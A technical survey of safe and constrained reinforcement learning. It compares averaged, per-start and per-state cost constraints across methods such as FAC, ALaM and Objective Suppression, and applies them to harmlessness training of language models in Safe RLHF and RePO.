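A zero budget also removes the differences between the four requirements. A weighted average of non-negative costs is zero only if the cost is zero from every start that has positive probability. If the expected cost from a given start is zero, then episodes from there have zero cost with probability one, and so does each step. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) uses the last part of this argument for a damage signal that is either 0 or 1. Limiting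 expected total damage to zero, limiting the damage in each episode to zero and banning damage at every step all allow the same policies.

A ban that applies at every step can always be written as a budget that must hold from every start state, by giving each violation a cost of 1 and setting the budget to zero. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only above a stable surface. Whether a release is acceptable depends only on the current state, and good behaviour in other episodes does not make up for a broken glass.

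One can find the permitted actions by first deleting every action that may cause damage immediately. A state with no actions left is unsafe, so one also deletes every action that may lead to it, and repeats this until nothing changes. For example, a car is on a road divided into cells, with an obstacle ahead. At each step the driver can change the speed by at most 1, and the car then advances by as many cells as its new speed.

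| Free cells ahead | Speed | What the deletions leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | nothing, because even speed 1 hits the obstacle |
| 2 | 3 | nothing, because braking to 2 leads to the row above |
| 3 | 3 | only braking |
| 6 | 3 | braking or keeping the same speed |

In general, the car needs $v(v-1)/2$ free cells at speed $v$. The remaining states and actions form an ordinary MDP. For any reward function, there is a policy that is optimal from all these states, so $\beta$ no longer affects the choice. In the example with A and C, a budget of zero would remove the risky action in both states and leave nothing to trade off between them.

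The deletions do not depend on the rewards, so a designer can first work out which actions are safe and then optimise. Castellano and colleagues call this a separation principle. In *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) derive matching optimality conditions for deterministic transitions, with one Bellman equation for safety and another for reward within the safe region. A policy that satisfies both is optimal from every state in that region.

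When a positive budget must hold with certainty, the agent may need to know how much of it is left. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which going left earns a reward, causes one unit of damage and leaves the agent where it was, while going right ends the episode. If $\Delta$ units of damage are permitted, the best plan is to go left $\Delta$ times and then right. The only feasible stationary policy always goes right, because a policy that goes left with any positive probability could exceed the budget. With a budget of zero, the agent doesn't need to track the remainder, because it is zero throughout any permitted episode.

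Once the remaining budget is in the state, the deletions work as before. The smallest budget that makes action $a$ safe in state $s$ satisfies

$$k^*(s,a)=\max_{s'}\Big[D(s,a,s')+\min_{a'}k^*(s',a')\Big],$$

where the maximum runs over all next states that can occur, and $D$ is 1 if the transition can cause damage and 0 otherwise. The agent may take $a$ whenever its remaining budget is at least $k^*(s,a)$. Only the possibility of a transition enters this formula, not its probability. An action with a 1% chance of one unit of damage has an expected damage of 0.01 but needs a budget of 1.

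The main weakness of a ban is that it ignores how unlikely a violation is. If every state carries an unavoidable 0.1% chance of a fault, the deletions leave nothing, just as they would if the fault were certain. The designer then has to accept a small positive budget. Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected undiscounted number of steps spent in such states. Limiting that number to 0.01 from every start state therefore keeps the probability of any violation at or below 1%. But because this budget is positive, the best stationary policy may again depend on $\beta$.

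### Feasible regions in control

Control engineers have long asked from which states a system can remain safe, and their answer does not involve a start distribution. They usually describe the constraint by a function $h$, with $h(s)\le 0$ in acceptable states. Recent learning papers, such as *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same form. A set of states is control invariant if, once the system is in the set, some choice of actions can keep it there forever. The largest control invariant set that contains only acceptable states is the maximum feasible region, which is the same region that the deletions produce.

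A state can satisfy the constraint now and still be outside the feasible set. The car with two free cells and a speed of 3 has not hit anything yet, but it will. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows the same failure in a simulated braking task. The controller plans five steps ahead and puts no special condition on the plan's final state. By the fourth step, it is braking as hard as it can and can no longer avoid violating the constraint.

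A controller that checks fewer future steps accepts more states at first but can guarantee lasting safety from fewer of them. Yang and colleagues prove this for constraints weaker than the full requirement on all future steps. A constraint that is too strict also shrinks the set of states with guaranteed safety, because it excludes states from which the system could have stayed safe.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, computes the region from the worst violation along a trajectory instead of a sum of costs. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) defines

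$$V_h^*(s)=\min_\pi\max_{t\ge 0}h(s_t),\qquad s_0=s,$$

and calls a state feasible if this value is at most zero. The agent then maximises expected return within the feasible region. A maximum over time is not a sum, so the linear program and the usual multiplier methods do not apply to it directly. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) notes that such methods need an additive substitute, and a count of violations with a budget of zero is one.

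The same paper assumes that all start states are safe, meaning that none violates the constraint at the outset. The car with two free cells would satisfy this assumption. Guaranteeing that a safe policy exists requires the stronger condition that the start states lie in the feasible region.

"Feasible" also has several meanings for a policy. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) calls a policy feasible if it stays safe from at least one state. Ma and colleagues require the budget to hold from every possible start state where it can be met. Yang and colleagues (2023) aim for policies that stay safe from every state in the maximum feasible region, whether or not episodes start there. A policy that is feasible in the first sense may be unsafe from most of the states where it will be used.

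### Start states from which no policy is safe

If even one possible start lies outside the feasible region, no policy meets the per-start constraint. Some infeasible starts are hard to rule out, such as a car starting too close to an obstacle.

Ma and colleagues apply their constraint only to the feasible start states. This keeps the problem solvable, but it can make the per-start constraint weaker than the averaged one. In the two-state example with $d=0.3$, L is infeasible and therefore exempt. Always moving then satisfies the per-start constraint, because its cost from R is 0. Its cost from L is 1, so at $\beta=0.5$ its average cost is 0.5, which violates the averaged constraint. Ma and colleagues also want the safest possible behaviour from infeasible starts, but their constraint does not require it.

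With one cost, a simple fix is to give each start a budget of $\max\{d,m(s)\}$. From an infeasible start, the agent must then incur the lowest cost possible. The cost-minimising policy meets all these budgets at once. In the two-state example, the agent would always stay in L, at a cost of 0.5.

However, the repair can lower the reward from other starts. Suppose the example with A and C also has a start X, from which an episode incurs a cost of 0.6 before it reaches C. With a budget of 0.5, X is infeasible, and minimising its cost means never taking the risky action at C. A stationary policy must then avoid that action in episodes that begin at C too, although their own budget would allow it half the time. This conflict doesn't arise with a zero budget, because no permitted action inside the feasible region adds cost. The policy there can maximise reward without raising the cost of episodes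 that enter from infeasible starts.

For the states outside, a designer still has to decide what counts as least bad. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) switches from maximising reward to minimising the worst future violation. Yang and colleagues allow other measures in their 2023 paper. One is the discounted number of steps with a violation. Another is $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps before the first violation, so that minimising it postpones the violation as long as possible. These measures can disagree. Take $\gamma=0.9$ and three courses of action from the same doomed start:

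| Violations | Discounted number | $\gamma^N$ | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| size 2, at step 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2 |
| size 3, at steps 3, 4 and 5 | 1.98 | 0.73 | 3 |
| size 1, at steps 1 and 2 | 1.71 | 0.90 | 1 |

The first course is best by the discounted number, the second by the time to the first violation, and the third by the size of the worst violation. If the violation is a collision and its size is the speed of impact, the size of the worst violation is probably the right measure. If help may arrive before the violation, postponing it may matter more than reducing its size.

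## Learning policies with a separate constraint for each state

A car's distance and speed can take infinitely many values, so a designer cannot solve a separate CMDP for each possible start. Since 2021, several research groups have instead trained neural networks to estimate how heavily a policy should weigh cost in each state.

### One multiplier per state

Ma and colleagues introduced feasible actor-critic (FAC). In actor-critic methods, the actor is the policy and the critic estimates the reward that will follow each action. FAC adds a critic for cost and a network that outputs a multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for any state. The policy should maximise, and the multipliers minimise,

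$$V_r^\pi(\beta)-\sum_s\beta(s)\,\lambda(s)\,\big[V_c^\pi(s)-d\big],\qquad \lambda(s)\ge 0.$$

If $\lambda$ were the same for every state, this would be the averaged constraint again. The factor $\beta(s)$ lets the algorithm estimate the sum from sampled states. It does not change the constraints, because for any start state with $\beta(s)>0$, $\beta(s)[V_c^\pi(s)-d]\le 0$ is equivalent to $V_c^\pi(s)\le d$.

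Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts and stores each state, action, reward, cost and next state in a replay buffer.
2. The critics learn from a random batch of these records. The cost critic moves its estimate $Q_c(s,a)$ towards the observed cost plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action.
3. The policy shifts towards actions with a high $Q_r(s,a)-\lambda(s)Q_c(s,a)$, where $Q_r$ is the reward critic's estimate. A bonus for randomness keeps it exploring.
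4. The multiplier network raises $\lambda(s)$ where the expected cost exceeds $d$ and lowers it where the cost is below $d$.

The multipliers change less often than the policy, and they start to change only once the cost estimates are close to the budget. Ma and colleagues found that both measures made training more stable.

After training, the size of $\lambda(s)$ indicates whether the budget can be met from $s$. In the two-state example with $\gamma=0$, an ideal version of the algorithm would give these results:

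| State and budget | Cost under the learned policy | Multiplier | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, $d=0.6$ | 0 | 0 | budget not binding |
| L, $d=0.6$ | 0.6 | 2 | budget exactly used |
| L, $d=0.3$ | 0.5 | grows without limit | no policy can meet the budget |

In the last row, every policy exceeds the budget by at least 0.2, so each update raises $\lambda(L)$. Once $\lambda(L)$ passes 2, the agent always stays, which is the lowest-cost behaviour available. The growing multiplier therefore makes the agent as safe as possible in L, even though the constraint does not apply to infeasible states.

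In practice, a multiplier never reaches infinity, so Ma and colleagues set a threshold based on the relative sizes of the reward and cost gradients, which was 2 in their navigation tasks. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) interprets multipliers the same way for autonomous driving, but adds a multiplier network to the training algorithm PPO and sets its own threshold.

Ma and colleagues prove that the multiplier of an infeasible state grows without limit. But as with a single multiplier, a large value does not prove that the budget cannot be met. In one of their test episodes, the multiplier exceeded 2 when moving blocks stood in the agent's way. The agent turned round and waited, and the multiplier fell after the blocks moved on. The state may have been infeasible, or the network may have overestimated the danger.

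### Training on replayed states

The formula above weights states by the start distribution, but the algorithm samples them from the replay buffer, which also contains states from the middle of episodes. FAC therefore trains the policy to keep the expected future cost within the full budget from every state it has visited. This is stricter than the per-start constraint and can greatly reduce the reward.

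For instance, suppose every episode in the earlier example with states A and C starts at A and then passes through C. The risky action costs 1 in either state and gives a reward of 3 at A and 1 at C, and the budget is 0.5. The best policy takes the risky action half the time at A and never at C, for a reward of 1.5.

FAC also has a multiplier for C. While $\lambda(C)$ is below 1, the agent always takes the risky action there, which incurs a cost of 1 and raises the multiplier. When $\lambda(C)$ is above 1, the agent never takes it, and the multiplier falls. The rises and falls balance only when the agent takes the risky action at C half the time. That uses up the whole budget for A, so $\lambda(A)$ rises until the agent always takes the safe action at A. The reward is then 0.5, a third of the maximum possible.

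The loss arises because the policy update at C uses only C's multiplier, although risk taken at C also counts towards A's budget. This calculation leaves out errors in the critics and the bonus for randomness. The balance point is the same for any mixture of starts at A and C, so the start distribution no longer affects the policy, but the policy is often far from optimal.

### Results on navigation and speed-limit tasks

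Ma and colleagues tested FAC in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. In Point-Button and Car-Goal, the agent collects rewards while avoiding obstacles, and each dangerous step has a cost of 1. At most 10% of steps may be dangerous, which corresponds to a budget of $0.1/(1-0.99)=10$ with a discount factor of 0.99. An episode counts as dangerous if more than 10% of its steps are dangerous.

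The three baselines constrain the average cost: CPO and two methods with a single multiplier, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian.

| Task and method | Return | Dangerous steps | Dangerous episodes in 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Button, FAC | 17.1 | 6.4% | 3 |
| Point-Button, CPO | 25.7 | 13.2% | 73 |
| Point-Button, TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 | 10.5% | 52 |
| Point-Button, PPO-Lagrangian | 20.5 | 11.1% | 66 |
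| Car-Goal, FAC | 7.5 | 6.1% | 8 |
| Car-Goal, CPO | 18.6 | 16.7% | 77 |
| Car-Goal, TRPO-Lagrangian | 12.5 | 12.3% | 69 |
| Car-Goal, PPO-Lagrangian | 11.0 | 9.8% | 47 |

On both tasks, FAC had far fewer dangerous episodes but also the lowest return. PPO-Lagrangian on Car-Goal illustrates the averaging problem most clearly, because it met the limit on average but exceeded it in 47 of 100 episodes. The other baseline results are weaker evidence, since those policies also exceeded the limit on average.

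The episode counts don't directly test the per-start constraint either, because that constraint limits the expected share of dangerous steps, not the share in each episode. A policy could average exactly 10% dangerous steps from every start and still exceed 10% in about half its episodes by chance. FAC had few dangerous episodes partly because its average was well below the limit. A single-multiplier method with a limit of 6% might also have had fewer dangerous episodes, but Ma and colleagues did not test one.

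They also plotted a histogram of cost values for batches of states during training on Point-Button. For TRPO-Lagrangian, the histogram was roughly symmetric with its peak near the budget of 10, so about half the states exceeded the budget even though the average roughly met it. For FAC, most states had cost values below 10.

Half of the states exceed the budget because the cost values are symmetric around their average. If a tenth of the states had a cost value of 55 and the rest had 5, the average would still be 10, but only a tenth of the states would exceed the budget.

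In three further tasks, simulated robots had to walk without exceeding an average speed of 1.5. FAC kept to the limit and had the highest return in all three. On the two-legged Walker2d robot, for example, its return was 1,651, while TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 1,483 and exceeded the limit with an average speed of 1.67.

A better learning algorithm could explain these higher returns. FAC builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old experience, while the baselines learn only from recent experience.

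### The claim that the stricter constraint costs no reward

As mentioned earlier, Ma and colleagues claim that the best reward under the per-start constraint is at least as high as under the averaged one (Theorem 9). Their Theorem 8 rules out a higher reward when every start is feasible, so the two best rewards would then have to be equal.

Theorem 9 assumes that the set of start states and the set of policies are both convex. It also assumes that reward is concave and cost is convex in the start state and policy jointly, and that some policy stays strictly below the budget from each start. Two separate states such as L and R do not form a convex set, so the two-state example does not test the theorem.

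In a small continuous example, the start state $s$ is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Only the first step counts, and a policy is a single number $u$ between 0 and 1, which the agent uses in every state. The reward is $u$, the cost is $s+u$ and the budget is 1.2. Reward and cost are both linear, so the convexity assumptions hold, and $u=0$ keeps the cost strictly below the budget from every start state.

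The averaged constraint is $0.5+u\le 1.2$, which allows a reward of 0.7. The per-start constraint must also hold at $s=1$, where $1+u\le 1.2$ allows a reward of only 0.2, so the theorem as stated is false.

The error is in a lemma used in the proof. If $f(x,y)$ is jointly convex, its minimum over $y$ is a convex function of $x$, not a concave one as the lemma claims. For example, the minimum of $f(x,y)=x^2+y^2$ over $y$ is $x^2$. The proof uses the claimed concavity to compare the value at the average start state with the average value over start states, so correcting the lemma reverses that inequality.

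The proof also assumes that the policy can fit every state separately, but the example uses a single number $u$ for all states. If $u(s)$ can differ between states, the gap narrows but remains. The per-start constraint allows $u(s)=\min\{1,\,1.2-s\}$, for an average reward of 0.68, while the averaged constraint still allows 0.7.

The convexity assumption no longer holds with such flexible policies. It requires the cost at the midpoint between two starts to be no more than the average cost at the two ends, but a flexible policy can choose a high-cost action at the midpoint and low-cost actions at both ends. To rule this out in a one-step problem, the highest-cost action at the midpoint would have to cost no more than the average of the lowest-cost actions at the ends, even when the ends are very close together. That is possible only if actions have no effect on cost, except perhaps at the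 edge of the set of starts. Policies then do not differ in whether they meet the budget, so the two best rewards are trivially equal.

In useful problems, the best reward is the same under both constraints only if some best policy under the averaged constraint meets the budget from every start state. This happens, for instance, when all episodes begin in the same state. Otherwise the stricter constraint lowers the best reward, which is consistent with FAC's lower returns in Safety Gym.

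### Deterministic policies that never settle

FAC's policies are stochastic, but engineers of safety-critical systems may want deterministic ones because they are easier to explain. In *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2022) look for a deterministic policy whose probability of eventual failure is at most $\theta$ from every state. If no action meets this limit, the agent should take the least dangerous one.

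The obvious method computes each action's failure probability under the current policy, discards the actions whose probability exceeds $\theta$, and picks the most rewarding of the rest. Lee and colleagues show that this method can switch between two policies forever, even when the probabilities are exact.

In their example, the agent chooses in state 1 between L, which heads towards failure, and R, which heads towards state 2. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in the opposite direction otherwise. From state 2, it returns to state 1 with probability 0.7 and reaches the goal with probability 0.3. Each step gives a reward of −1, so failing quickly gives a higher return than taking many steps. The limit $\theta$ is 0.85.

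| Current policy | Failure probability of L in state 1 | Failure probability of R in state 1 | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.82 | 0.59 | L |
| L | 0.89 | 0.73 | R |

The probability is 0.82 if the agent takes L once and R on any later visit to state 1. But a stationary policy that chooses L there must do so on every visit, which raises the probability to 0.89. The method then rejects L and returns to R, which makes L look safe again.

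A randomised policy could take L about 82% of the time and reach the limit exactly. Chang's earlier test would compare L with the current policy's failure probability of 0.59 and reject L immediately, which would avoid the switching.

Lee and colleagues instead make each rejection permanent. Once L fails the test, it stays forbidden, and the policy settles on R. But estimates are poor early in learning, and a single bad one could permanently ban a good action. They therefore apply the test to the probability of failure within one step, then within two steps, and so on up to a horizon $N$. The one-step probability does not depend on the policy, so the process has a stable starting point. Since the set of permitted actions can only shrink, it stops changing after finitely many steps.

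In the example, L passes the test for horizons of up to four steps, where its failure probability is 0.847, but fails at five steps, where the probability is 0.878. A horizon of four steps would therefore be too short.

Lee and colleagues also compared the methods in a larger grid world with a cliff, where the agent moves in the intended direction half the time and in a random direction otherwise. For limits around 0.8, the obvious method kept switching and classified some unsafe policies as safe. The recursive version, with a horizon of 15, settled without violations. In larger learning problems, such switching is easy to mistake for ordinary noise.

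The same three researchers extended this work in *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* (2023), which proves that their example has no uniformly optimal deterministic policy. Always choosing L gives a failure probability of 0.89 from state 1 and 0.62 from state 2. This makes it infeasible from state 1, but it is optimal from state 2, where its value is −2.05, compared with −2.99 for R. If the limit applied only to the average over start states, L would be allowed as long as at most 86% of episodes began in state 1.

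The paper also introduces an update rule and proves that it cannot keep switching forever. This rule is more cautious than the recursive method and never tries L in the example. A relaxed version uses hysteresis, which makes the current choice depend partly on earlier ones. This version has no such proof, but it stayed stable in the example and learned less cautious policies than the other two methods. Its policies also responded more consistently when the researchers raised the permitted failure probability.

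### Reducing the weight on reward near danger

Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, propose a constraint that applies to actions as well as states. In their Uniformly Constrained MDP, the expected future cost must be within the limit for every state-action pair that the policy can reach:

$$Q_c^\pi(s,a)\le d\quad\text{whenever } \pi \text{ reaches } s \text{ and takes } a \text{ there with positive probability.}$$

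This prevents an agent from balancing a high-cost action against a low-cost one in the same state. In the two-state example with $d=0.6$, moving from L has a cost of 1, so the agent is never allowed to move from L. The per-start constraint allows it to move a fifth of the time.

The constraint still averages over what happens after the action. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a car that meets another vehicle at a narrow corridor. Entering is riskier than giving way, so a ban on risky states would keep the car out. Their constraint lets it enter if it can expect to get through safely.

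Their training method, Objective Suppression, replaces the multiplier network with a formula. A first version would look at each recorded step and train for reward if no danger followed, or for safety if it did. Such abrupt switching makes the updates noisy, so the final version blends the two aims. With a single type of cost, the policy shifts towards actions with a high value of

$$e^{-\kappa Q_c(s,a)}\,Q_r(s,a)-w\,Q_c(s,a)\,Q_c(s,a),$$

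where $w$ and $\kappa$ are positive constants. The weight on reward is near 1 when the expected cost is low and falls towards 0 as it rises. Dividing the weight on cost by the weight on reward gives an implied multiplier of $w\,Q_c\,e^{\kappa Q_c}$. For $w=\kappa=1$, this is 0.11 at an expected cost of 0.1 and 2.7 at an expected cost of 1.

Zhou and colleagues' derivation shows only that the method resembles a solution to their constrained problem, although they call it a solution. They assume that the limit $d$ is small and drop it from the update. A true multiplier would keep rising until the cost met the limit, and would be zero where the limit did not bind, but theirs does neither. The limit matters only because they combine the method with Recovery RL, in which a second policy takes over when a proposed action looks too risky.

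They tested this combination against Recovery RL alone on a simulated four-legged robot and a driving simulator.

| Task and method | Reward | Collisions | Other violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, Recovery RL | 1,280 | 6.5 | 0.42 (collapsing) |
| Robot, with suppression, $\kappa=3$ | 1,215 | 4.4 | 0.43 |
| Robot, with suppression, $\kappa=1$ | 1,176 | 2.9 | 0.54 |
| Driving, Recovery RL | 125 | 0.24 | 33 (leaving the lane) |
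| Driving, with suppression | 83 | 0.08 | 13 |

In the driving task, collisions fell by two thirds and reward by one third, a larger loss than the "small decrease" Zhou and colleagues describe. On the robot, the lower $\kappa$ gave fewer collisions but more falls, so $\kappa$ needs tuning. In simulations based on proprietary driving data, the method reduced the collision rate by 2% and harsh braking by 38%. Zhou and colleagues then deployed it on a fleet of real vehicles and report similar performance, but give no figures. All these results are averages, so they don't show whether the limit held for every reachable state and action.

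### Making multiplier networks more stable

Ma and colleagues acknowledged that FAC's training can oscillate. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this partly to the network that outputs the multipliers. Even a single multiplier reacts late to changes in the policy and then overshoots. With a network, raising the multiplier in one dangerous state can also raise it in safe states nearby. When the policy stops visiting a dangerous area, further training can also erase the correct multipliers there.

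The paper's method, ALaM, makes two changes. Write $F(s)$ for the expected future cost from $s$, which should be zero. ALaM adds a penalty proportional to the square of the violation, so the policy responds immediately instead of waiting for the multiplier to grow. It then computes a target for each sampled state,

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s)=\max\{\lambda(s)+\rho F(s),\,0\},$$

and trains the network to match it. The penalty factor $\rho$ rises by 1% whenever violations remain too large, up to a maximum of 5. With $\lambda(s)=1$, $\rho=2$ and $F(s)=0.3$, the target is 1.6.

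FAC instead adjusts the network's weights directly, so the change in $\lambda(s)$ depends on the network as well as on the violation. Suppose the network has one weight $w$ and outputs $w$ in one state and $3w$ in another. If only the second state exceeds the budget, the update changes its multiplier nine times as much as it would change the first state's multiplier if only the first state exceeded the budget by the same amount.

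The paper proves that the multipliers converge and that any policy the method converges to is optimal. The proof assumes that the networks can represent any function exactly, that reward is concave in the policy and that cost is convex in it. Concavity and convexity hold for occupancy measures but generally not for policies, and the paper notes that switching to occupancy measures is difficult when every state has its own constraint.

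The experiments covered eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with five training runs each. All the multiplier methods used SAC, so the comparison isn't complicated by different learning algorithms, as Ma and colleagues' results are. ALaM had the best overall balance of return and cost. FAC oscillated strongly and became too cautious on the harder Button tasks, where the single-multiplier version of SAC severely violated the constraints. Replacing ALaM's targets with FAC's direct updates increased the oscillations.

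The experiments used a limit of 0.1 on expected discounted cost, instead of zero, to avoid excessive caution. This limit permits, for example, a 10% chance of one immediate violation. The reported costs are again averages over episodes.

### Tests from other start states

None of these papers trains a policy with per-state constraints under one start distribution and measures its cost under another. The closest experiment is Ma and colleagues' braking task, but it uses the averaged constraint. They trained a policy on starts spread evenly over all distances and speeds from which the car could stop, then ran it from a grid of 10,000 starts. The starts where the policy avoided a collision did not match those where a collision was avoidable. They did not report the same test for FAC.

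The evidence on how ALaM handles unfamiliar states comes from maps of its multipliers. As speed increased, the multipliers rose over a wider area around obstacles, even at speeds that were rare in training. This is the correct pattern, because braking distances are longer at higher speeds. FAC's network rated almost the whole area as dangerous at high speed. The maps show the networks' estimates, but not the costs the policies incur when episodes start in unfamiliar states.

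In practice, a per-state constraint is most likely to fail in rare states. Both FAC and ALaM train on batches of 256 replayed states. If a group of states makes up 0.1% of the replay buffer, about three quarters of the batches contain none of them. The networks' outputs for those states then depend largely on training in other states.

Running a fixed number of episodes from each group of start states, as suggested earlier for measuring average costs, would show whether the policy also stays within budget from the rare groups.

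## Prompts as start states in the safety training of language models

Developers who train language models to avoid harmful answers must also choose between a limit on the average and a separate limit for each start state. They usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Adding a limit on harmfulness makes this last step a CMDP.

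| CMDP | Training of a language model |
|---|---|
| Start state | Prompt |
| Start distribution | How often each prompt occurs in the training set |
| Action | Next token (a word or part of a word) |
| Later state | Prompt plus the tokens written so far |
| Reward | Helpfulness score of the finished response |
| Cost | Harmfulness score of the finished response |

Every state contains the prompt, so a stationary policy can base its actions on where the episode began. If the policy could answer each prompt independently, and each prompt had its own limit, one stationary policy would be optimal for every mix of prompts. In practice, one neural network answers all prompts with the same parameters, so training on one prompt can change the answers to others.

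Developers set the start distribution when they choose the training prompts. The safety training in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses five harmful prompts for every harmless one. Ordinary users probably send far more harmless prompts than harmful ones, so the average cost in use may differ greatly from the average in training.

### Safe RLHF's limit on the average

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) say that *Safe RLHF* was the first work to combine RLHF with a cost constraint. Crowdworkers ranked responses to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost $C(x,y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is positive if the cost model rates the response as harmful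 and negative if it rates it as harmless.

Dai and colleagues first state their aim as $C(x,y)\le 0$ for every prompt and every response the model might give. They found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, because it covers all potential responses. They therefore replaced it with a limit on the average,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[C(x,y)\big]\le d,$$

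where $\beta$ is the distribution of prompts. The average has the same form as the expected reward, so the usual method with a single multiplier applies. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls this the standard objective for constrained RLHF.

According to Dai and colleagues, adjusting the budget $d$ controls the probability of harmful responses. But limiting the average cost alone does not limit that probability, because costs can be negative, and one response with a negative enough cost can offset any number of harmful ones.

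"Safe RLHF: Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" describes training Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds, with the mix of prompts changed before each round. The model soon responded safely to most of the original safety prompts, so from the second round researchers searched for new prompts that made it respond harmfully. Each round was therefore a CMDP with a different start distribution. On a separate evaluation set, human reviewers rated 53.08% of the original model's responses as harmful, but only 2.45% after the third round. All the models answered the same evaluation prompts, so these figures do not measure how a model's average cost changes with the mix.

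### Safety compensation

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "safety compensation" for cases where very safe responses to some prompts offset harmful responses to others. Suppose the responses to two equally common prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average cost is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second response is harmful.

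If the second prompt has weight $w$, the average is $-10(1-w)+5w=-10+15w$. The unchanged model therefore exceeds the limit once $w$ is above 2/3.

| $w$ | Average cost of the same two responses | Highest cost allowed for the second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −7 | 40 |
| 0.5 | −2.5 | 10 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2.5 |

The last column assumes that the first response still costs −10. At $w=0.5$, further training could raise the second response's cost from 5 to 10 if that made the response more helpful. A car that starts too close to an obstacle cannot avoid hitting it, but a language model can nearly always refuse, so a harmful response usually reflects the policy rather than the prompt.

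The scale of the costs makes it easy for low costs on some prompts to offset high costs on others. The classification part of Dai and colleagues' cost model treats $1/(1+e^{-C})$ as the probability that a response with cost $C$ is harmful. Lowering the cost of a refusal from −5 to −10 reduces this probability from 0.7% to 0.005%, which makes almost no practical difference. But in the average cost, it offsets an increase from 0 to 5 for another equally common prompt, where the probability of harm rises from 50% to 99%.

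When Peng and colleagues trained with Safe RLHF's algorithm, the average cost met the limit while the number of unsafe responses rose. They also trained Alpaca-7B on three sets of prompts. Before training, the model's average cost was above the limit on one set, close to it on another and below it on the third. Near the end of training, about a third of the responses in each batch of 128 were still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under Peng and colleagues' method.

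### Limits on prompts and on responses

A limit of zero on harmfulness can apply at three levels, and each condition in the table implies those above it.

| What the limit covers | Condition |
|---|---|
| The average over all prompts | $\mathbb{E}_x\mathbb{E}_y[C(x,y)]\le 0$ |
| The average response to each prompt | $\mathbb{E}_y[C(x,y)]\le 0$ for every $x$ |
| Every response | $C(x,y)\le 0$ for every $x$ and every possible $y$ |

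A per-start constraint limits the average cost for each prompt, so it still allows some harmful responses. Suppose a model refuses a prompt nine times in ten, at a cost of −10, and otherwise gives a harmful response, at a cost of 5. The average cost is −8.5, well within the limit, but a user who sends the prompt ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful response.

A constraint on every response rules this out, but a language model can rarely meet it exactly because it normally gives every token a positive probability. Any harmful response that fits within the length limit therefore has some chance of appearing, though training can make such responses very rare.

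### Penalising only the positive costs

Peng and colleagues' method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), aims to keep every response within the limit. It replaces $C$ with its positive part, $C^+=\max\{C,0\}$, so harmless responses count as zero and can't offset harmful ones. In the two-prompt example, the average positive cost is $5w$, which is above zero whenever the second prompt occurs. As with any zero budget, the prompts' frequencies do not affect feasibility.

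Each training step works as follows:

1. The language model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the responses.
2. For harmless responses, the update aims only at a higher reward $R$.
3. For harmful responses, it aims at a higher value of $(R-\lambda C)/(1+\lambda)$.
4. The penalty weight $\lambda$ rises in proportion to the batch's average positive cost, and it never falls.

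If a batch contains the costs −10 and 5, Safe RLHF lowers its multiplier $\lambda$ because the average cost is −2.5, while RePO raises $\lambda$ because it counts the negative cost as zero and gets an average of 2.5.

Peng and colleagues prove that the penalised problem is equivalent to one with a limit on every response if $\lambda$ can grow without bound. The penalty is then unlimited for any policy with a positive chance of a harmful response and zero for all other policies. In practice, they cap $\lambda$ at 15 for Alpaca-7B and at 80 for Llama3.2-3B, which keeps the penalty from growing too fast to control. With a finite $\lambda$, a harmful response can still be worthwhile if its extra reward is large enough.

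Once $\lambda$ reaches its cap, the problem is an ordinary MDP with a fixed penalty. The mix of prompts then matters only because the policy uses the same parameters for every prompt and rare prompts have little influence on training.

### How safe the trained models were

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains directly on preference data, for helpfulness and safety one after the other. They used the cost model to evaluate responses to prompts from the dataset used in training, and GPT-4 for responses to a broader collection of prompts.

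| Model and method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
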